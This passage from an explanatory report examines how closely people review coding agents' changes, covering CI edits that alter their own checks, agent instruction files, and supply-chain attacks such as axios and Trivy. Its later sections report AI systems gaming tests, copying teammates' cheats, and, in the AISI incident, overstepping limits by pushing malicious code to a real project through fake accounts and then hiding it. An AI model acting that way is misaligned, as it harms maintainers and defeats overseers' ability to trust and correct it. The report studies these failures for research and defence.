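For three of the five agents, projects merged CI changes more often than other changes, though the difference for Claude Code could easily be chance. The merge rate for all five agents combined is lower for CI changes, partly because of Codex. Codex has the highest merge rates and produced most of the pull requests in AIDev, but it edits configuration files less often than the other agents, so it raises the average mainly for non-CI changes. Its merge rates may be high because, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest, developers give it simpler and better-defined tasks.

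Merge rates don't measure how closely anyone read these changes. A lower rate could mean that reviewers were stricter or that the changes were worse.

Ghaleb also examined 99,930 CI runs on GitHub Actions. They succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request had changed the CI configuration and 74.87% when it had not. Ghaleb concludes that agents' CI changes are as reliable as their ordinary code and that most may not need extra scrutiny. But a CI file determines what counts as success, so similar success rates don't establish that the changes are reliable.

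### When a change alters its own checks

If a pull request changes the checks meant to test it, passing those checks is no longer independent evidence that the change is sound. Soualhi and Suleiman call this problem circular verification.

Suppose an agent reorganises the ferry project's tests and updates the CI file to match, but accidentally leaves out the folder that contains the retry test. The same pull request introduces a bug in the retry code. The test that would have caught the bug never runs, so every check passes.

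Passing CI is good evidence that a change is sound only if a faulty change would probably have failed. Suppose 20 of 100 changes are faulty, and CI passes every sound change and catches 15 of the faulty ones. Then 85 changes pass, and five of those, or about 6%, are faulty. If each change also altered the CI file so that CI caught nothing, all 100 would pass and 20% of them would be faulty, so developers would learn nothing from a pass.

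Soualhi and Suleiman write that a pass on such a change offers "zero independent assurance", which is too strong as a general rule. In the original ferry pull request, the developer edited the CI file only to add a test run on a newer version of the language. All the old tests still ran, so passing them still gave some assurance. But a reviewer can only know this by reading the edit.

Another solution is to judge a change by rules it can't alter. Anthropic's Code Review service, in which Claude comments on pull requests, can follow a project's review instructions from a file called REVIEW.md. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the service uses the copy already in the project and ignores any new version in the pull request.

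### How often does anyone read these changes?

Soualhi and Suleiman studied merged pull requests from two datasets, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M, and looked for mixed ones, which changed both application code and infrastructure. Infrastructure included CI files, automation scripts, and the files that describe the servers and containers a program runs in. About 4.5% of agent-written pull requests in each dataset were mixed, compared with 3.3% of human-written ones, which only MOSAIC-3M contains. Nearly three quarters or more of the mixed pull requests included a CI file.

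Mixed pull requests tend to change more files, and larger changes may take longer to merge regardless of content. The researchers therefore matched each one with a pull request by the same agent that changed only application code. The two had to involve the same group of programming languages, a similar part of a project, such as the user interface, and a similar number of application files. Either both changed tests or neither did. About 30% of the mixed pull requests had no close enough match, which left 687 pairs from AIDev and 80 from MOSAIC-3M. The researchers also matched 79 pairs of human-written pull requests in the same way.

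The paper describes its study as causal, but the two pull requests in a pair could come from different projects with different review habits. The matching also couldn't account for how difficult each task was.

In AIDev, the median mixed pull request took 16.60 hours to merge and the median application-only one took 3.47, a difference of 13.13 hours. That difference covers all 687 pairs, reviewed or not, although the paper's abstract presents it as a delay for changes that people reviewed. It also overstates the typical delay. When the researchers subtracted the times within each pair, the median difference was 0.84 hours, or about 50 minutes. The two figures can differ this much because some mixed pull requests took very long and others merged almost at once.

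A statistical model that adjusted for size and project popularity estimated that mixed pull requests took 3.24 times as long to merge. CI files had the largest effect, at 3.83 times. MOSAIC-3M showed no clear delay. The median mixed pull request there merged in 2.21 hours, compared with 2.93 for the median application-only one.

The researchers also counted pull requests that merged without any comment or review from a person other than the author.

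| Dataset and author | Pairs | Application code only | Application code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDev, agents | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| MOSAIC-3M, agents | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| MOSAIC-3M, people | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Between 43.1% and 56.2% of agents' mixed changes were merged without outside review, compared with 19% of people's. The median time to merge these unreviewed changes was 26 minutes in AIDev and 31 minutes in MOSAIC-3M. For changes that people reviewed, the median was 49.80 hours in AIDev and 15.59 hours in MOSAIC-3M.

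In AIDev, agents' changes were slightly more likely to get outside review if they included infrastructure, but in MOSAIC-3M they were less likely to. Soualhi and Suleiman take this as a sign that people oversee agents' infrastructure changes inconsistently. However, the gap in MOSAIC-3M was only 11 pull requests across 80 pairs, and it was borderline statistically significant.

The datasets also differ in their mix of agents. Claude Code wrote 47% of the agents' mixed pull requests in MOSAIC-3M but only 5% of those in AIDev. AIDev had no list of changed files for 5,004 of Claude Code's pull requests, 94.5% of its total for the period, because GitHub doesn't supply one for very large changes. The AIDev result is therefore almost no evidence about Claude Code, and the two results may conflict partly because the agents differ.

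These gaps in AIDev also forced the researchers to use old data. By March 2026, file lists were missing for about 66% of its pull requests, so the researchers studied only those opened in June and July 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and by early 2026 people were reviewing many more of the agents' changes. The figures of 43.1% and 56.2% could be well out of date, but nobody has published newer ones for infrastructure specifically.

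The earlier finding that outside contributors' agent-written changes had 63.7% lower odds of human review comes from 2,232 pull requests of every kind in MOSAIC-3M, so it doesn't show that reviewers neglect agents' infrastructure changes in particular. It does make it less likely that the unreviewed changes came only from maintainers merging their own agents' work. A project can prevent unreviewed merges to its CI files by requiring a person to approve every change to them.

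### Files that instruct agents

Many projects now contain files, with names such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, that give coding agents instructions for working on the project. Developers write these instructions in ordinary language, and they might cover which command runs the tests or which folders to leave alone. The files resemble documentation, but a mistake in one can affect everything an agent later does in the project.

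GitHub Agentic Workflows combines such instructions with CI. A developer writes one file that starts with settings, such as when the agent should run and what it may change, and then describes the task. A program converts the file into a GitHub Actions workflow, which starts the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. For example, one project uses an agent to label each issue assigned to Copilot.

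*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,248 of these files from 276 projects. The median file had 58 lines of settings and about 557 words of instructions, which is a lot for a reviewer to read. Of the 348 files with at least 120 days between their first and last recorded changes, developers were still updating 78.2% in the fourth month. The share is probably lower for workflow files in general, because this group excludes files that developers wrote once and never changed.

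Some projects use these files much like dependencies. Of 365 projects with such workflows, 108 (29.6%) built at least one from an instruction file kept in another project. If the other project's developers edit that file, regenerating the workflow can bring in the new instructions. Khelifi and colleagues recommend recording the exact version in use and reading the changes before updating.

In a sample of 288 files, 9.4% included instructions for dealing with prompt injection. The others may still have been protected, because developers can also limit an agent through its settings. In one of Microsoft's projects, the instructions tell the agent to post at most one comment, and a setting enforces the same limit. The setting is the stronger safeguard because an agent may fail to follow an instruction.

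Developers often don't specify what a coding agent's access token allows it to do. *GHAgentCI* (2026) covers 9,265 CI workflows that call coding agents, including ones built without GitHub's system. Among those that start when somebody opens an issue or posts a comment, 85% restrict who can trigger the agent, but only 19% specify the token's permissions. The other 81% rely on defaults, which may or may not be strict.

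Agents can also propose changes to their own instructions. In Microsoft's .NET project, one agent looks for CI failures, another tries to fix them, and a third reviews their work daily and suggests edits to the instructions. After the second agent wrongly tried to change a cryptography test, the third proposed a rule sending such cases to the responsible experts. People reviewed the rule before it took effect. Without that review, the agents would have been rewriting the rules for their own work, another form of circular verification.

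Khelifi and colleagues didn't measure how often people review these files. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) were the first to measure this for agent instruction files in general, in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*. They examined 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 popular projects, up to April 2026, and found that about 72% had no comments raising a genuine point about the instructions.

In 949 pull requests (33%), reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file, partly because 69% of the pull requests also changed other kinds of file, most often code. Of the 792 pull requests that got a substantive comment on the instructions, 194 were reviewed only by AI systems, so people made such comments in at most 21% of all the pull requests sampled. The share across all projects is probably lower, because the sample included only pull requests with at least one comment from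 a person or program other than the author.

Reviewers seem to comment on instruction files about as often as on ordinary code, so these figures don't show that they neglect instruction files more. Yang and colleagues found some relevant comment, substantive or not, in 42% of the pull requests. In the studies of test files described earlier, reviewers commented on 36% to 43% of production files when a change also included tests. The comparison is rough because those studies counted files rather than pull requests and mostly predate AI reviewers.

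The stronger reason for concern is that instructions for agents lack the tests that code has. A program that uses the wrong folder name will usually fail. In one of the pull requests that Yang and colleagues examined, the instructions for agents mentioned a folder that the project had never contained. No test would have failed because of it, and the error was noticed only because someone who knew the project read the file.

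## How have attackers reached projects through lightly checked updates?

In a supply chain attack, the attacker reaches victims through software the victims depend on. Most of the well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 began with stolen credentials. The attackers took over an account used to publish a popular package and released a harmful version under the package's usual name. Other projects then adopted it as a routine update, sometimes within minutes.

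### The axios compromise of March 2026

JavaScript programs use axios to send requests over the web. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), published by Google's threat intelligence group.

Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, described the attack in a post-mortem quoted in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. About two weeks before the attack, people posing as staff of a real company approached him. They invited him to a convincing chat workspace and then to a video meeting, where he installed what he thought was a missing update. It gave the attackers control of his computer and, through it, his npm account. Vanderlee and Carrera attribute the attack to a North Korean group.

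At 00:21 UTC on 31 March, the attackers published axios 1.14.1. This version added a dependency that axios had never used before, which contained the malicious code. The dependency had first appeared on npm about 18 hours earlier. Five minutes after the axios release, GitGuardian saw the first public project change its manifest to the bad version, in a commit by Dependabot.

At around 01:00, outside observers noticed the attack, and the attackers published a second bad version, this one in axios's older 0.30 series. Users reported the problem on axios's GitHub page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. At 01:38 another axios developer warned users about the deleted reports and contacted npm. Both versions were gone from npm by 03:15, so the first had been available for just under three hours.

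By then, some projects had already merged the update. In JHipster, a tool that generates web applications, Dependabot proposed the update 40 minutes after the release, and auto-merge accepted it 16 minutes later. JHipster's rule allowed auto-merge for everything except major updates, and the attackers had numbered their release 1.14.1, which made it look like a patch.

### How the bad version spread

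GitGuardian found at least 895 public repositories with a change that introduced a malicious version of axios. When it analysed how the changes had got there, 527 of the repositories were still available.

| How the change arrived | Repositories | Share of the 527 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct push, without a pull request | 313 | 59% |
| Pull request | 214 | 41% |
| Pull request opened by a bot | 154 | 29% |
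| Pull request opened by a bot, then merged | 95 | 18% |
| Pull request opened by a bot and merged by a bot | 50 | 9% |

Each of the last three rows is a subset of the row above it. Dependabot opened 111 of the 154 bot pull requests, and Renovate opened 30.

GitGuardian, which sells security products, concludes that automated systems in hundreds of repositories had "handled the attacker's distribution" within hours. Bots opened pull requests in 154 repositories, but they carried the update from proposal to merge in only 50, fewer than one in ten of the repositories analysed. Direct pushes were the most common route into these projects, outnumbering pull requests by about three to two. A direct push skips the stage at which a colleague would normally review the change. GitGuardian doesn't report who made these pushes. Some may have come from scripts or coding agents, and others from developers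 who ran an install command and saved the result.

Leaving the merge to a person wasn't much of a safeguard either. Bots merged 50 of the 154 bot pull requests, and people merged 45 of the remaining 104. The other 59 may have stayed unmerged because a developer was suspicious, or because nobody looked at them before the news broke.

Those 59 also show that the figure of 895 includes projects that never accepted the bad version. In other ways the count is too low, because it leaves out private projects and computers that installed the release without leaving a trace on GitHub. If axios's downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 1.7 million would have occurred while the first bad version was available. Most would have been of older, safe versions, so this is not an estimate of the number of victims, but it suggests that a search of public repositories can capture only a little of the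 activity. Vanderlee and Carrera report that Google helped affected customers in 13 countries and at least 15 industries.

### Could a reviewer have caught it?

Suppose the ferry project used axios and Dependabot proposed the update that night. The update would have changed one version number in the manifest. The lockfile would have shown the new version, its checksum and an entry for the unfamiliar dependency. A developer who opened the lockfile and looked up the dependency on npm would have found that it was less than a day old, which is a good reason to wait.

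This is a good reason to check the list of packages in an update, or to use a tool that points out new ones. But the developer would have needed to check before anyone knew there was an attack, and new names in a lockfile are common. Checking would also have come too late to protect the CI machine, which normally installs an update as soon as the pull request opens. The damage there would depend on which passwords and keys were available. A careful reviewer could still have kept the bad version out of the project, and so off the computers of colleagues and users.

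Closer review within axios wouldn't have helped, because the attackers used the stolen account to publish directly to npm, bypassing the project's pull requests.

### eslint-config-prettier, July 2025

The axios attack closely resembled one from the previous summer on eslint-config-prettier, a package of settings for tools that check and format JavaScript code. ReversingLabs, which also sells security products, reports that the package's maintainer fell for an email faked to look like it came from npm. On 18 July 2025, the attackers used his credentials to publish several malicious versions that tried to infect Windows machines. ReversingLabs says the exposure lasted about two hours, but the timestamps it gives (15:51 and 18:40) are nearly three hours apart.

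ReversingLabs searched GitHub for the checksum of one malicious version and found it in 46 lockfiles, including one in a Microsoft project. Once a release is known to be malicious, its checksum makes the affected projects easy to find.

ReversingLabs also describes a project at Dott, a company that runs fleets of shared bikes. Dependabot opened the pull request and another bot approved and merged it, so the change had a recorded approval that didn't require a person to look at it. Before ReversingLabs noticed the problem, Dependabot had replaced the bad version with a clean one released three days after the attack.

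ReversingLabs says the attack probably had a significant effect, mainly because of automated updating, but its evidence is thin. It found several projects where bots had brought in the bad version, though it doesn't say how many, or how many machines the malware infected. Many CI machines run Linux, where malware written for Windows would probably have done nothing.

A reviewer of Dependabot's pull request would have had even fewer clues than with axios, because the malicious code was inside the package itself. A developer who downloaded the new version and compared it with the old one would have been more likely to notice the attack, because the new version contained a compiled Windows program, which a package of formatting settings has no obvious need for. Few projects make that comparison for a routine update to a development tool.

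### From Trivy to Checkmarx to Bitwarden

Some projects received malicious code in March 2026 without any update to review. Many projects run Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, in CI through a reusable component called trivy-action. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole credentials from the Trivy project in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which the attackers then used.

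A project's CI file usually refers to a component like trivy-action by a version label, and the component's owner can move that label to different code. On 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 labels to malicious code. Projects that used one of these labels fetched the malicious code on their next CI run, with no change to the CI file and no pull request. The code stole credentials and then ran the normal security scan, so developers saw the result they expected. Aqua Security says it contained the attack in about three hours, but advises anyone who used trivy-action during a period of about 12 hours to assume their credentials were exposed.

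Closer review would not have helped these projects, because there was no change for anyone to read. Some more cautious projects had specified the exact code they wanted by a long identifier, which nobody can redirect, instead of a label. GitGuardian found a few cases in which Renovate then replaced that identifier with the malicious one. A reviewer could have noticed that the identifier had changed while the version number had not, but few people would see anything wrong with one long string of characters replacing another.

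The stolen credentials led to further attacks. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, traced a breach of the European Commission's cloud accounts to the Trivy compromise. The stolen data may concern 42 of the Commission's internal clients and at least 29 other EU bodies.

Another victim was Checkmarx, a security company that used Trivy in its own CI. Checkmarx (2026) says the attackers entered its GitHub repositories on 19 March and published malicious versions of several of its tools a few days later. It removed those versions and replaced some credentials, but again not all of them. The attackers struck again on 22 April, when anyone who downloaded Checkmarx's scanner KICS from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, between 12:31 and 12:59 UTC could get a malicious copy.

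Dependabot fetched that copy for at least one project. GitGuardian describes a victim whose CI ran the malicious code during an automated update, giving it access to the project's credentials. GitGuardian doesn't name the victim, but security researcher Rami McCarthy's *Checkmarx Attack Chain* (2026) identifies it as Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, and says the code stole a credential for publishing Bitwarden's software on npm.

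About nine hours after the bad KICS copy disappeared, a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line tool appeared on npm. It was available for 93 minutes and was downloaded 334 times, according to McCarthy. Bitwarden says it found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' stored passwords. The company connects the incident to Checkmarx but doesn't explain how the attackers got in, so only the other two accounts support Dependabot's involvement.

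A person reviewing Dependabot's change at Bitwarden would have had to act within minutes, and the code did its harm when CI ran it. Staff at Docker, which runs Docker Hub, caught the bad copy. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far in 2026* (2026) explains that a new upload triggered a check within about half an hour. The upload matched no release by Checkmarx, and its build record pointed to a source repository only a day old. Docker's staff could see that something was wrong without finding the malicious lines, and their one check protected every project that would have downloaded the copy later.

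### LiteLLM and the coding agent

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a common way to use AI models from different companies. Its developers linked the library's compromise to the Trivy attack. *Security Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaff, reports that two malicious versions reached PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, on 24 March 2026 and stayed available for about 40 minutes.

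During that time, a coding agent was working on a small machine-learning experiment that depended on LiteLLM. GitGuardian, which helped investigate, reports that the agent updated the project's lockfile, apparently on its own initiative. The update downloaded and ran the malicious version. The company's monitoring did not cover the experiment, and the infection was noticed only because the computer was under unusually heavy load.

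The agent installed the malware accidentally, by making an ordinary update at a bad moment. A developer who ran the same command that morning would have installed it too, but would at least have known that an update had taken place. Agents can also install packages far more often than people do, and in throwaway projects that nobody keeps track of. This is a single case at an unnamed company, so it can't show how often agents have spread malware in this way.

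The agent installed the package on the machine where it was working before there was a pull request to read, so better review of the pull request wouldn't have prevented the infection. Pinning dependencies to fixed versions did protect some users. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that its official Docker image was unaffected because the image pins its dependencies.

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but attackers got through again on 21 October. LiteLLM reports that this time its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A digital signature is supposed to prove that a release came from its usual publisher. This release did come from the publisher's system, so anyone who checked the signature would presumably have found nothing wrong.

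### Attacks that a reader could have seen

In two smaller cases, the attack did leave a visible trace in the project's own code. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a coding agent that, while working with a developer, added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project as a new dependency. North Korean attackers had reportedly uploaded the cryptocurrency-themed package. As a direct dependency, it would have had its own line in the manifest, and a reviewer could have asked who published it and why the project needed it.

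In 2025, the maintainers of an extension for the code editor VSCode merged a pull request from a newly created GitHub account, according to ReversingLabs. The pull request contained more than 4,000 lines of useful code and two lines that brought in a malicious dependency. Reviewers could have caught the dependency by reading the change, and such a large contribution from a new account was a reason to read it closely. But files in large changes tend to get fewer review comments.

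Closer human review can help most in cases like these, where somebody proposes a new dependency and a reviewer can question it. When a project updates a package it already trusts, the reviewer usually sees only the new version number.

### XZ Utils

The attacks on axios, Checkmarx and LiteLLM depended on reaching many projects before anyone noticed. The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, took more than two years. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in late 2021. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that the project's only maintainer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and could then publish releases.

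The releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let the attackers into computers running affected versions of Linux. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because remote logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He reported it on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run.

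The backdoor in XZ Utils got through even though nobody had to rush a decision about the project. Part of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test data in files that weren't readable text, so a reviewer who opened them would have learned almost nothing. Another part, which activated the backdoor, was only in the release archives that Jia Tan published, so someone who read every change in the repository would never have seen it.

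Imtiaz and Williams found that package updates often contain files that are missing from the public repository, and that most of these files seem harmless. Distributions were accustomed to release archives that differed from the repository, so the extra material in XZ Utils didn't stand out.

A second maintainer with enough time and authority might have made the attack harder by asking how the attacker, Jia Tan, had produced the test data, or by trying to rebuild the release from the public code. But XZ Utils had one overworked volunteer, and Jia Tan had joined to share the reviewing.

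## Could coding agents themselves take advantage of thin review?

People planned the attacks on axios and XZ Utils, and a coding agent accidentally installed the malicious LiteLLM release. An agent could also put something harmful into a project without an outside attacker. How worrying that is depends on why the agent did it.

### Error, shortcut or intent

Suppose the ferry project's agent writes retry code that gives up too early, along with a test that doesn't detect the problem. The agent may have made an error, such as misreading the request. It may have been unable to get the code to work and taken a shortcut by writing a test that would pass anyway. Or it may have acted with intent, meaning that it knowingly pursued an aim its overseers would reject, such as making the service fail, and relied on nobody reading the test.

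The pull request could look the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence. To show that errors collect where review is thin, they would need to audit lightly and closely reviewed files with equal care and compare the mistakes that remain, but they wouldn't need to know the agent's reasons.

To show that an agent takes shortcuts, researchers need a task in which it can pass the checks without doing the work, and an instruction that forbids doing so. To link shortcuts to thin review, they would also have to vary how closely anyone checks the result.

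Intent is the hardest to establish. Researchers would need to show that the agent acts despite having information that its overseers would object, even after they have removed any innocent explanation. They would also need to show that it uses a neglected file more often when told that the file is neglected. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, considers it much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than to find out what it can do.

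### The AISI incident of July 2026

The clearest public case of an agent trying to get harmful code past a reviewer comes from UK AISI's testing. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no solution within the rules. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the models' behavior, because Mythos 5 also went outside the intended scope in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

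Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 opened a pull request containing malicious code on a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the code, much as other accounts had pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils. When somebody publicly challenged the pull request, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

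AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm, but the earlier incident report adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

The incident is better evidence about pressure on reviewers than about thin review, since a person examined the pull request and turned it down.

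### Did Mythos 5 have reason to think the maintainer was real?

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If that conclusion had been reasonable, the attack would look more like an error. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. A simulator supplied the result of every action, so nothing reached the real internet.

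During a long run, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model resume the task or asked it about the situation.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. After the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

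Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited the project's CLAUDE.md file as evidence, although many human developers keep one for their coding agents. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

Mythos 5's behaviour is closest to an extreme shortcut, which the model used deception to protect. An honest mistake is a weak explanation, because the model kept attacking after the researchers had corrected the mistake. There is also little sign of a hidden aim, since AISI had set the goal and the model pursued it by means that AISI would never have allowed. The explicit ban stopped the model in 22 of 25 replays, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed determination to defy its overseers.

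### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had already failed several times at a cybersecurity task. They ran each scenario two to five times per model and recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
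|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models scored 0% for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so it might have gone further in an easier scenario. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was out of scope or harmful. Zero attempts in 300 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

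Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this or better training explains the improvement. If it was recognising the test, the good results may not carry over to ordinary projects, where a model has less reason to expect to be watched.

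For OpenAI's models, the rate instead rose, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it is unclear how it would have acted if it had treated them as real.

### How cheating spreads among agents

During the AISI incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how bad behaviour spreads between agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of them ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

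Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Agents were instructed not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, while four of 68 team agents cheated without it.

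Of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The 4% is probably low partly because some problems are harder to cheat on, and agents working on them would be more likely to see honest work. In another experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
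|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat therefore had a large effect on all three models, though their starting rates varied a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat at all, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Anthropic's models in general. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

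Cheating also carried over to new problems, but mainly within one conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The effect might therefore be weaker in a project that starts a new agent for each task, unless the agent finds the earlier cheat in the code.

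Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so how far cheating spreads evidently depends on the task.

### When agents review agents

In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and decided whether to accept it. It approved only one of 172 cheats, and nearly all the cheats carried a "rejected" label. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated too. Vaid suggests that the record may have shown agents a way to cheat that worked, as well as giving them a sign of what the team would tolerate.

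This suggests that a project can't judge an AI reviewer only by how many bad changes it blocks. On GitHub, a rejected pull request normally stays visible, where other agents may read it. An approved bad change could do more damage, because later agents may treat it as an example to follow. If a reviewing agent accepts a ferry test that checks nothing, the next agent may write its own test the same way.

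Adding a line to the record to show that an audit had reversed an acceptance only reduced copying of cheats from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. Following a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one labelled "accepted".

These experiments can't show how often agents cheat in real projects, where agents can usually pass the tests honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents were trying to pass a check, so the results are about shortcuts rather than secret plans to harm a project.

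A smaller experiment under more ordinary conditions had a different result. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, gave Claude Code a small project with a failing test that it could pass only by hard-coding the expected answer or changing the tests. In some runs, the code already contained a trick of this kind, with a comment saying it had been approved in an earlier pull request. Claude Code did not hard-code the answer in any of the 200 runs.

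Mawer thinks agents cheat when a project's acceptance rules reward it. The choice of model could explain the difference between Mawer's and Vaid's results equally well, since Mawer used only Claude models and the one Claude model in Vaid's experiments didn't cheat either.

The agent didn't remove the old trick in any of the 80 runs that contained it. This isn't misconduct, because nobody had asked the agent to clean up other code. But it means that a bad change, once approved, can remain even after many later agents have had a chance to question it.

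### Tests that found no sabotage

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked more directly for harmful intent by testing whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. Two of the models often refused to help with safety research, but an overseer can see an open refusal.

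In later tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6 and more often produced output that misrepresented its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do either. AISI cautions that its tests cover a limited number of scenarios and that models may act differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Evidence of shortcuts is much easier to find than evidence of sabotage. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding of cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

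Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for serious incidents in about 481 million of the company's own transcripts, mostly from testing and training. A filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

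The scan is good evidence that such break-ins were rare in those records. It is much weaker evidence about subtle code sabotage, which an agent could commit without internet access. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions seem justified.

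### Do agents choose files because nobody reads them?

No public evidence shows a coding agent choosing a lightly reviewed file because it was lightly reviewed. The AISI incident comes closest, but Mythos 5 found its target by searching GitHub for projects related to the theme of the exercise.

Mythos 5 did notice signs of thin review. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it sometimes pointed out that the maintainer's pull requests merged within about a minute with nobody else involved. But it offered this as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, not as a reason for choosing the project.

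A cluster of agents' mistakes in neglected files wouldn't be evidence that the agents chose to take advantage of thin review, because reviewers miss more mistakes in those files. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in source files and ten in tests, and reviewers catch six in the source files but only two in the tests. Four mistakes then remain in the source files and eight in the tests.

To detect whether agents prefer to put bad changes in thinly reviewed files, researchers would have to tell them which files get close review, change that information between runs, and see whether the agents put their bad changes in different files. Neither Vaid nor Järviniemi and colleagues did this, so their experiments couldn't have revealed such a preference.

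## How much protection comes from waiting before adopting a new release?

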